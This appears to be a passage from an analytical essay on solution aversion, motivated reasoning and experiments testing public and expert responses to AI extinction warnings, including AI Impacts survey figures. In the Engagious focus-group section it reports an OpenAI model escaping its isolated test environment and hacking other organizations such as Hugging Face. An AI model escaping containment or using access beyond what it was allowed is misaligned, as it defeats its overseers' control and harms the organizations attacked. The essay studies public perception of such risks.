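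In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. Some then evaluated a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, while others evaluated a policy that relied on the free market, for example through innovative green technology. According to Duke University's press release, *Denying problems when we don't like the political solutions* (2014), 22% of the Republicans who evaluated regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% of those who evaluated the market policy. The choice of policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs about the temperature rise.

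A gap of 33 percentage points is very large for such a small change to what people read. The odds of agreeing with the statement were more than four times as high with the market policy, equivalent to about 0.8 standard deviations by a standard conversion. Dent, Benedict and colleagues (2021) collected 396 effect sizes from 76 American experiments on climate change messages, and the average was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The comparison is a little unfair because that average includes people nobody expected to respond, while the 33 points come from the group Campbell and Kay expected to respond most.

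Even so, the true effect is probably smaller than 33 points. If, for example, thirty Republicans saw each version, the margin of error on the gap would be plus or minus about 23 points. In an experiment of that size, a gap must also be around 25 points or more to be statistically significant, so any significant gap is likely to be an overestimate. The result also depends on the scoring, because Campbell and Kay sorted people's estimates by whether they reached the figure in the statement. Someone whose estimate drops from 3.3 degrees to 3.1 therefore counts as no longer believing the statement, although he expects almost the same amount of warming.

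The home break-in experiment looked for the same bias on the other side of politics. Participants read about break-ins alongside a proposal either to loosen gun laws or to tighten them. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happen when the remedy was looser laws. This suggests that people of any politics may deny facts when the remedy offends them, and that conservatives aren't unusually prone to it. Kay concluded that researchers could predict who will deny a problem by asking whom its remedy threatens.

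#### What the remedy tells an honest reader

Observational equivalence is a problem here too, because an honest reader can infer something about the source from the remedy. A gun-control supporter who reads about violent break-ins next to a call for looser gun laws may suspect, perhaps rightly, that a gun lobby chose the figures.

In the climate experiment, everyone read the same estimate before evaluating a policy, so the policy can't have affected how they first read it. But the policy may still have changed their minds about where the estimate came from.

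Some participants may also have wanted to look consistent. Someone who has just condemned a carbon tax may feel that agreeing about the warming would make him look callous, and so give a lower figure than he believes. That would be a lack of candour rather than motivated reasoning. A private follow-up a week later that mentioned no policy might reveal this.

Some people at the time thought the idea of solution aversion could help with persuasion. In Physics Today's *Journalists examine the “solution aversion” response to climate science* (2014), Steven Corneliussen quotes the *New York Times* columnist Andrew Revkin, who had complained for years that campaigners mixed climate science with their favourite policies, sometimes in a single sentence. But Chris Mooney of the *Washington Post* warned against assuming that praising clean energy as a free-market solution would depolarize the issue.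 An experimenter can avoid mentioning a carbon tax, but its opponents will bring it up in public debate.

### Later experiments

*Not My Pandemic*, the closest follow-up, applied the idea to COVID-19. In September 2020, the researchers showed 438 Americans, about half of them Republicans, one of two one-minute videos. One stressed strict government policy and the other market competition. Neither mentioned a specific measure such as masks, so that people's feelings about it wouldn't interfere. Both ended with expert estimates that 280,000 Americans would die by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they did not. Participants then gave their own estimates for each case.

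Conservatives gave higher estimates after the market video than after the government one, as solution aversion predicts, and liberals' estimates didn't change significantly. But the predicted pattern appeared in only two of four tests, which examined political ideology and support for free markets separately, each in two scenarios. It appeared for ideology only in the scenario where people followed the guidelines, and for free-market support only in the scenario where they didn't. Solution aversion gives no reason to expect that combination, so this is modest support at best.

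After watching the market video, liberals did become less willing to support emergency authorization of vaccines, which relaxes the usual approval rules. The authors count this as a form of solution aversion too, but it is a change of mind about policy, and a liberal can fear a rushed vaccine without denying that the virus is dangerous.

Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, dealt with the problem of prior beliefs more directly. They chose issues on which liberals and conservatives did not initially differ, and paired them with solutions that suited one side. In four experiments, the two sides moved apart. People took the problem less seriously when the solution conflicted with their politics, and more seriously when it suited their politics. The researchers call the second reaction "solution attraction". Because the two sides started with similar views of the problem,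 those views can't explain the later difference.

This doesn't rule out honest distrust of the messenger, since people may still infer from the solution which party is raising the issue. One of the experiments also suggests that party rivalry plays a part, because the effect seemed to depend partly on the zero-sum belief that one party can gain only at the other's expense. People who believe this may object to a remedy because it would be a win for their opponents, whatever it does.

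Kafka and colleagues also measured issue salience, which is slightly different from disbelief. It includes how concerning an issue is and how much priority it deserves. Priority depends partly on what anyone can do. If the only available remedy would make things worse, people can sensibly give the problem lower priority while believing in it as firmly as before. Two of the three researchers also wrote the original 2014 paper, so an independent team still needs to repeat the work.

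#### Separating the motives

A dislike of regulation could come from a person's values or from loyalty to a party that opposes it. Bayes, Druckman and colleagues tried to separate such motives in *When and How Different Motives Can Drive Motivated Political Reasoning* (2020). They encouraged Republicans to focus on being accurate, on their moral values or on their group identity, and then showed them different messages about climate change. The motive they encouraged partly determined which messages were persuasive. If that is right, knowing that someone is engaged in "motivated reasoning" is not enough to decide how to respond, because a message that suits someone protecting his values may not persuade someone protecting his standing among friends.

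One finding in this line of work has since failed to replicate. Wolsko and colleagues (2016) reported in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* that conservatives responded more favorably to environmental appeals when these were framed in terms of conservative values, such as patriotism. Voit and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in two preregistered studies, and the conservative framing did not bring conservatives' environmental attitudes or intentions closer to those of liberals. This doesn't refute solution aversion, which concerns what an appeal asks for rather than how it is worded. But both ideas led people to expect that a few well-chosen sentences would narrow a political divide, and in the better test of value framing they did not.

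### When the fact itself is unwelcome

People may also resist a fact that is unwelcome regardless of the remedy. Feinberg and Willer reported in 2011 that dire messages about climate change could backfire among people who strongly believe that the world is just. These people became less skeptical when the message presented the problem as solvable and more skeptical when it presented the problem as unsolvable. Willer, Abeles and colleagues acknowledge in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021) that psychologists still disagree about whether dire and solvable messages work together in this way and whether the effect depends on a person's disposition. Readers might also have an honest reason to doubt a hopeless message, since people who say that nothing can be done are often exaggerating.

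There is clearer evidence that some people avoid learning unwelcome facts. In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2017) offered students tests for two types of herpes virus: type 1, which usually causes cold sores, and type 2, which people fear more because it usually causes genital herpes. About 5% of the students gave up $10 to avoid the type 1 test, and about 16% did so to avoid the type 2 test. The large majority didn't pay to avoid either test.

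A student who pays to avoid a test may well suspect that she is infected, so paying doesn't show that she believes she is healthy. Her choice may also be rational, since neither virus has a cure and some people would rather live without the worry. Similarly, some people tell Meindertsma that he is right about AI but that they'd rather not go into it. Most of them can't do much about advanced AI, so learning more would frighten them and change little. A legislator or the head of an AI laboratory doesn't have that excuse, because they can act on what they learn.

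#### Self-affirmation

If people resist a fact because it threatens their self-image, making them feel secure about themselves first should help. Psychologists call this self-affirmation, and usually do it by asking people to write about a value that matters to them and is unrelated to the fact. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000), in *Do Messages about Health Risks Threaten the Self?*, tried it on sexually active students who watched a film about AIDS. Half of the students who had affirmed a value bought condoms afterwards, compared with a quarter of the others, and 78% took a leaflet, compared with 54%.

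This design has an advantage over changing the remedy, because writing about friendship or music teaches people nothing about AIDS and so gives them no good reason to respond differently to the film. If the exercise does make people accept the risk more readily, something other than the evidence must have made them resist it. That could have been low mood rather than a threatened self-image, but neither is a good reason to doubt the risk.

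Self-affirmation seems to have only a small effect on acceptance. Epton and colleagues (2015) combined many health experiments and found that it increased acceptance of messages by about 0.17 standard deviations on average, though its effect on behaviour was roughly twice as large. In politics it may hardly work. In *Self-affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), Lyons, Farhart and colleagues reported that several separate teams consistently found little effect, using different exercises and measuring outcomes such as policy attitudes, factual beliefs and conspiracy beliefs.

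AI researchers would still be a natural group to try the exercise on. Bengio thinks many of them find it painful to consider that their work may contribute to something terrible. If he is right, researchers who first write about being good parents or friends should accept more of the claim that AI is dangerous than researchers who don't, and the exercise should make less difference for people outside the field. Researchers who warn about AI should get the same exercise along with some reassuring evidence, in case their self-image depends on being right about the danger.

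### Reminders of death

Terror management theory gives a more elaborate account of how fear affects belief. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed it in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They proposed that people ease their fear of death by feeling part of something meaningful that will outlast them, such as a nation or a religion. Reminding people of death should therefore make them defend their worldview more strongly and think worse of its critics.

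In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about something harmless, such as watching television. American participants might then read one essay that praises the United States and one that criticizes it, and say what they think of the authors. According to the theory, people who wrote about death should prefer the patriotic author by a wider margin. A review by Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) counted 277 experiments of this general kind and found a fairly large average effect of about 0.75 standard deviations.

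In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues tried to repeat one of these experiments, from 1994, at 17 laboratories. They had 1,550 participants after exclusions, far more than the original. Some laboratories used a version that the original researchers had advised on, and others designed their own. Klein and colleagues hoped to learn whether such advice helps a replication succeed, but they couldn't tell because neither version produced the effect.

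Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who defend the theory, replied in 2020 to an early version of these results. They pointed out that the analysis included laboratories with fewer participants than the registered plan required. When they excluded those laboratories, they found an effect in the version that the original researchers had advised on. Their complaint is fair, because registering a plan in advance is supposed to stop researchers from making such choices after seeing the data.

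But Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data under many rules about whom to include, and most of the analyses gave evidence against an effect. The estimated effect ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 standard deviations. Even if the highest figure is correct, an experiment would need about 970 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most of the older experiments were far smaller, so a large average effect across 277 of them may mainly reflect which ones researchers chose to publish.

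The theory's prediction about AI is also unclear. A warning about human extinction is a reminder of death, so it should make people defend their worldview. Someone who believes in technological progress might then reject the warning more firmly, while someone who distrusts large corporations might embrace it. Unless a researcher measures people's worldviews first, either reaction fits the theory.

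Terror management theory does make a more direct prediction about denial. According to the theory, people defend their worldview mainly once thoughts of death have left their conscious attention. While they are still thinking about death, they are supposed to push the threat away, for example by telling themselves that they are healthy or that death is a long way off. "Dangerous AI is decades away" would fit this description. The failed replication in *Many Labs 4* means that people who explain AI skepticism by citing terror management theory can't rely on its best-known experiments. It doesn't show that frightened people accept warnings about AI calmly, because the study did not test whether people push the threat away while they are thinking about it.

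### How to test solution aversion on AI

Surveys show that people who worry about AI also tend to want stricter rules. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), for example, respondents who thought current regulation was not strict enough had a 59.8% probability of being strongly concerned that AI will become uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% for those who thought current regulation was appropriate. These figures fit both the common assumption that worry leads to support for regulation and the theories of solution aversion and solution attraction, in which attitudes to regulation can also affect worry. They are weak evidence about aversion in particular, because someone who thinks the current rules are appropriate needn't dislike rules.

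*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between packages of AI regulation. Respondents who saw AI as more of a risk more strongly preferred regulation aimed at safety rather than innovation. Their views of the risk were less closely related to their preferences about how to regulate AI and whether to do it nationally or internationally. If a dislike of government control often led people to deny the risk, one might expect a closer link between how risky they think AI is and whom they want to regulate it. This is only weak evidence against widespread solution aversion, because the researchers measured how risky people thought AI was but did not vary it, and a respondent can have strong views about who should regulate AI without finding any option threatening.

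Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests whether people doubt the danger of advanced AI because they dislike the proposed remedy. Such an experiment would give all participants the same evidence of danger, such as a summary of safety tests, and randomly assign them to read about voluntary standards that companies set for themselves, a government licence for training the most powerful systems, an international halt, or no remedy at all. Without the no-remedy group, a researcher couldn't tell whether a halt makes people doubt the danger or voluntary standards make it easier to admit.

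The questions need careful wording, and they should keep the three claims apart:

- For the capability claim, participants could estimate the chance that somebody will be *able* to build AI that outperforms human experts at nearly all mental work by 2040, if no law prevents it.
- For the danger claim, they could estimate the chance that such systems would cause a catastrophe if companies built them and governments did nothing.
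- For the policy claim, everyone could rate all three remedies, including those they hadn't read about.

The questions include "if" clauses because a remedy might work. Someone who has just read about an international halt may think a catastrophe has become less likely because the halt would prevent it. If participants were asked only how likely a catastrophe is, this confidence in the remedy would look like denial of the danger.

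The experiment should also separate a dislike of the remedy from what the remedy reveals about the people proposing it. Half of the participants in each remedy group could read that the experts who wrote the summary recommend the remedy, and the other half that the researchers picked it by lot from a list. Participants' general views on government regulation would have to come from an earlier survey that didn't mention AI. Different explanations would then predict different changes in the danger estimate when a halt replaces voluntary standards:

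| Explanation | If experts recommend the remedy | If researchers pick it by lot |
|---|---|---|
| Solution aversion | Falls among people who dislike regulation | Still falls among them |
| Solution attraction | Rises among people who already wanted AI companies under control | Still rises among them |
| Distrust of people who call for a halt | Falls | No change |
| Belief that experts ask for a halt only if the danger is grave | Rises | No change |
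| Honest opposition to a halt | No change, but support for a halt is low | No change, but support for a halt is low |

When experts recommend the remedy, several of these effects would occur at once and partly cancel out. The groups whose remedy is picked by lot would show the effect of the aversion alone, provided participants believe the choice was random.

The experiment would have to be large. Thirty people per group are enough to detect a gap as wide as the one Campbell and Kay found among Republicans, but an 80% chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points requires about 390 per group, and a gap of five points requires nearly 1,600. With seven groups, that comes to about 2,700 or 11,000 people, not including anyone who doesn't dislike regulation, because only those who dislike it are expected to show aversion.

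The result of such an experiment is hard to predict. Motivated reasoning may distort estimates about AI more easily than estimates of warming, because people have no agreed figure like 3.2 degrees to start from. But Republicans had spent years hearing about carbon taxes and which party wanted them, whereas many people have never heard of a licence for training AI and may not feel strongly enough about it to deny anything because of it. Kafka and colleagues' results suggest that those feelings could strengthen quickly once a party adopts one of the remedies.

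A result from the general public also wouldn't apply directly to AI developers, the people whose motives are most in dispute. An international halt would affect an ordinary respondent very little, but it could end a developer's career, so developers may be more averse to it. They also know more about the evidence, which gives them more honest reasons to reject a summary of safety tests. Testing them would require recruiting several hundred people from a small profession, and many would guess the purpose of the experiment.

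## Experiments that put AI risk messages to the public

Several researchers have shown people warnings about AI and measured the effect. Their experiments can't test solution aversion directly because they didn't compare remedies. But if fear or identity makes people resist the idea of an AI catastrophe, the experiments might show that warnings reduce belief in the danger or leave it unchanged.

### The Seismic Foundation's message test

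Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for the warnings most likely to make people act. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI. In October 2025 they tested eighteen short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered fifteen questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least persuasive, thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message scored zero if people picked it as most and least persuasive about equally often. The paper uses this score as its measure of a message's potential to mobilize, though respondents didn't have to take any of these actions.

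Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often chose the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

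Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can noticeably lower a theme's average. Mental health did poorly largely because of a message about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have averaged zero. Extinction might also have scored higher with better-written messages.

People can accept a message that still scores low. When they must choose between messages, some theme has to come last, even if they believe all eighteen. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may still find a message about jobs more persuasive because he is about to lose his. The extinction theme looks less unpopular when people rate their worries separately. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls, including Seismic's own, in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's survey, 57% were concerned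 about AI's effect on jobs. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that majorities of Americans consider the risks of superhuman AI good reasons not to develop it.

People who object to the warning that AI could cause extinction often don't deny the danger. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the reasons people gave for disagreeing. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and others said that other threats were more urgent.

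Messages about weapons of mass destruction also fall under the danger claim, because they concern misuse. They appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so some people who are unmoved by a warning about extinction may still respond to a different warning about mass death.

#### Why the extinction messages did badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The message test can't distinguish between them, because any of them would lower the score, as would an honest belief that extinction is unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

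Their first explanation relies on terror management theory, whose best-known experiment failed to replicate in *Many Labs 4*. The explanation also fits poorly with other evidence in their paper. They report that news of teenagers' suicides linked to chatbots produced far more internet searches than AI extinction did, and that focus group participants kept bringing up these deaths, even though such stories are also reminders of death. They also count *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a successful warning, and explain that its viewers could draw on memories of the Second World War and images of Hiroshima. If that is right, people can respond to a message about mass death if they can compare it with something familiar.

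#### The five-country survey

In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. They ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment, though only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. In a Swedish follow-up, Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026), respondents expected AI to make almost everything worse and were more negative than those in the other five countries.

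Trippenbach and colleagues also sorted the respondents into twenty groups by attitude. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily and trust it more than most people do, yet they are acutely worried that it will take their jobs. The "World Guardians" feel that their own jobs are fairly safe, but they are almost twice as likely as the average respondent to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations.

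*On the Razor's Edge*, the Seismic Foundation's press release for the survey, says the data "proves that AI already is a matter of public concern" and that this concern is about to become mainstream. But AI ranked low on the public's list of problems in the same survey. The foundation's interest in mobilizing people may affect how it reads these results.

### Testing "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

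Trippenbach and colleagues predicted that most people would dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and suggested that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings about existential risk.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the book. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Twenty-nine people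 raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

Most of the audience didn't dismiss the message, but they had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk. Before it began, 93% agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 70% in a national poll in 2023. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results overstate the change. Some who stayed may also have felt pressure to agree. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and one of them gave the talk.

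People who knew the subject well changed their estimates least. Of the fifteen who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. An argument that someone already knows gives them no new reason to change their mind, so this doesn't necessarily show resistance among experts. Ten experts are also too few to support much of a conclusion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a better test, in which experts read randomly assigned arguments.

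More surprisingly, familiarity made no clear difference to people's estimates before the talk. If hearing the arguments raises estimates permanently, people who had heard them many times should have started higher. Perhaps the effect wears off, or people who read more about the subject also find good counterarguments. A follow-up survey a few months later would show whether the newcomers had kept their higher estimates.

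### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested extinction stories on people who had not chosen to hear about them. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Three groups each read five headlines and opening passages, either about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

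People who read the five extinction headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who read nothing. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the difference was 0.31, but it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. We can't say whether the headlines changed people's views of AI's capabilities or of its danger, because the question asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each harm.

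Hoes and Gilardi tested the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. If it does, people who read about extinction should rate those harms as less serious. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which fell just short of significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the third result is consistent with a drop of no more than about 0.2 points. Ratings of how likely those harms were also showed no clear change.

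The distraction objection therefore has little support as a claim about what ordinary readers believe. Participants also continued to think immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. But someone who rates two harms as equally serious may have time to act on only one. Researchers could test whether extinction stories affect how people spend their time by showing them the headlines and then making them choose which harm to act on.

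The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present risks is often about institutions rather than readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open whether stories about extinction distort research funding or regulators' attention. A government with one small AI office may have to choose between dangers that its citizens can worry about at the same time. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

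### Fear and trust

In their second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked about feelings toward AI and support for AI policies, but their article reports no results for either. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports results for fear, although its participants read science news rather than warnings. In the spring of 2024, 1,491 American adults from a nationally representative panel each read three short items, on language, medicine and dating. Half read about advances in AI and half about other scientific advances. After each item, they rated how much they trusted the advance and how afraid and excited it made them.

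People trusted the AI advances less than the non-AI ones, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating. But the items also differed in other ways. On dating, one group read about chatbots like Replika that people treat as romantic partners, while the other read about the brain chemistry of love. A person can dislike the idea of a chatbot girlfriend without distrusting AI in general. The gap was smallest for medicine, where the items were more alike, with one about detecting cervical cancer and the other about treating ovarian cancer. Since everyone read some kind of science news, the experiment also can't show whether AI news lowers trust compared with reading nothing.

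Fear seems to explain a small part of the gap. The items about AI made people more afraid, and frightened people trusted the advances less. Nikolova and Angrisani estimate that fear accounts for about a sixth of the gap for language and around a tenth or less for the other two topics. These shares are uncertain because people reported fear and trust at the same time, so distrust could have caused the fear.

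These readers trusted AI less, whereas we might expect them to trust it more if people deny the danger of AI to reassure themselves when it frightens them. But Nikolova and Angrisani didn't ask whether AI could cause a catastrophe or whether governments should regulate it, and someone can distrust a chatbot without thinking that more advanced AI might kill people.

### Dates, messengers and a real incident

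If people ignore AI risk because it seems far away, giving them an earlier date should worry them more. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes how two researchers, Menon and Zhang, tested this idea. In March 2024 they told three groups of Americans that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and gave a fourth group no date. Participants then said when they expected AI to take over their own and other people's jobs, how worried they were and which policies they supported.

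People who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the latest, and Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". Another possible explanation is that people doubted the forecast, which would have been reasonable for someone who read in March 2024 that AI would threaten jobs within two years. According to ScienceBlog, Menon and Zhang didn't test whether the forecasters' credibility mattered. A worker could also accept the date but expect someone else to lose their job.

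The messenger seemed to matter in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In these focus groups, conservative and liberal men and women listened to a script and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. The script in late July argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

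Participants supported six specific policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So people can accept much of the policy claim without accepting the most extreme version of the danger claim. It is also harder to attribute the conservatives' doubts to solution aversion, since they were fairly receptive to these policies. But they disliked "more regulation" in general because they mistrusted bureaucracy, and this could still have influenced them.

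Between the two rounds, more details emerged about an OpenAI model that had escaped its isolated test environment and hacked other organizations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story for the August groups. Most participants had not heard it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

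Reader B gives laboratories' warnings no weight but can still learn from what an AI system does, so he should behave this way. Someone determined not to believe in the danger would be more likely to explain away the incident too. The horrified participants evidently didn't respond to their fear by denying the danger, at least while they were in the room.

This comparison is weak evidence because Engagious reports no effect size and did not assign people to the two scripts at random. The second script also differed in other ways, such as acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which might have disarmed some skeptics. A proper test of messengers would give everyone the same warning and randomly vary whether it came from an AI executive, an independent scientist or a politician from the listener's own party.

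### Backlash and avoidance

Few people in these studies seem to have reacted against the warnings, but most of the studies could not have detected such a reaction.

| Study | Which claims moved | Emotions | Backlash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Beliefs not measured in the message test | Not measured | Not measurable from a ranking |
| Kestin and Soares | Capability and danger together rose, as did agreement with the CAIS statement | Not measured | Six of 89 people lowered their estimates |
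| Hoes and Gilardi | Capability and danger together rose slightly | Feelings toward AI, but no results in the article | None on average |
| Nikolova and Angrisani | None measured | Fear and excitement | Less trust in AI advances, which isn't disbelief in danger |
| UC Merced, on Menon and Zhang | No significant rise in alarm about jobs | Worry | None reported |
| Engagious | Danger seemed more plausible after the incident | Horror, noted informally | None reported |

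None of these studies reports a result for anger. This is a serious omission, since someone who resists a warning because he dislikes the people issuing it may be angry rather than afraid.

Averages can also hide a backlash. If a headline raises the average rating by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, it may have moved a quarter of readers up one point and left the rest unchanged, or it may have moved 45% up one point and 20% down one point. Hoes and Gilardi's participants answered only after reading, so the average can't show which happened. Kestin and Soares could follow individuals, but some people would change their answers over an hour even without a talk, so the six who lowered their estimates may not have been reacting against the talk.

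The scoring can also hide a backlash. *Paper Summary*, about an earlier test of extinction messages on American and Dutch people, counted a message as effective if someone raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. It counted both unchanged and lower estimates as "no effect", so it didn't separate people who became more skeptical from people whose estimates stayed the same.

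Separate questions about belief and policy would also help. The registration for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial planned for June 2026, lists separate measures of people's expectations about AI in the labour market and their support for regulating AI. The trial could show whether one changes without the other, though the beliefs it measures are about jobs and income rather than catastrophe.

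Avoidance is harder to study with these experiments, because the participants had agreed to take part or had come to hear the message. At home, they could scroll past it. Researchers could adapt Ganguly and Tasoff's method by letting participants give up part of their payment to skip an article about AI and extinction. A comparison group would need the same option for an equally grim article about nuclear war, since people may just not want to read about the end of the world.

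## Surveys of experts and the public

Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, and so he assumes that one exists. Surveys of AI researchers can show whether it does, and whether doubters tend to have something to gain from doubting.

### How many researchers accept a serious chance of catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the results of its latest survey, which ran in December 2024. One question asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,489 people who answered gave a mean of 18% and a median of 10%, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých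 AI laboratoří* on the Czech news site SMARTmania.

According to Kestin and Soares, the previous survey, in 2023, had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on a question with this wording. The median therefore doubled while the mean rose by less than two points. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace 2024) reported that this share was already between 37.8% and 51.4% in 2023, depending on the exact question, so a fairly small number of researchers could have produced the doubling.

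People also quote the 10% loosely. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about superintelligent AI, described it in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) as the chance that "this technology kills us all if we keep building it". But the survey question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. In NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts gave the same 10% chance to a much milder event. They estimated the chance that, without more safeguards, AI would within five years cause over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, a threshold that a bad enough financial crash would meet.

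Researchers who accept a serious chance of catastrophe are often optimists. In a 2023 survey, 68.3% of researchers thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but 48% of these optimists, about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. There was something like a consensus that the danger isn't negligible, and respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks deserves more priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better.

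Researchers' views on when AI will surpass humans depend heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they put the 50% point at 2116. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that many researchers have no settled view, so what they want to be true could easily influence their answers in either direction.

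#### The people who didn't answer

About a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey responded, compared with 15% in 2023. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey.

If half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as the rest, then a third of all the researchers contacted hold that view. For the real share to be only one in ten, half of the worried researchers must have responded but only about one in eighteen of the others.

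A difference that large is hard to believe. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey, Grace explains that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, which means few people quit because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines provide the most useful check, because worry about extinction is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey. Their median answer was also 5%.

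Grace is defending her own survey, but others can check her arguments. She also reports some biases. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, but they gave higher chances of catastrophe, so their underrepresentation would have made the survey's estimate of that risk too low. The latest survey had a lower response rate, and the 2023 checks may not apply to it.

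A University College London (UCL) survey seems to contradict these findings. It asked over 4,000 researchers what worries them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that "our survey suggests not". But a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may well name misinformation as their main worry, because it is already happening. The Seismic Foundation's message test had the same weakness. AI Impacts also reports that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4%.

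### What the doubters have read

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field looked more closely at the doubters. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

Field's survey had 111 participants, but its career percentages are consistent with a total of only 86, including 57 academics and 14 people from industry. The safety researchers' average answers are consistent with a group of seven.

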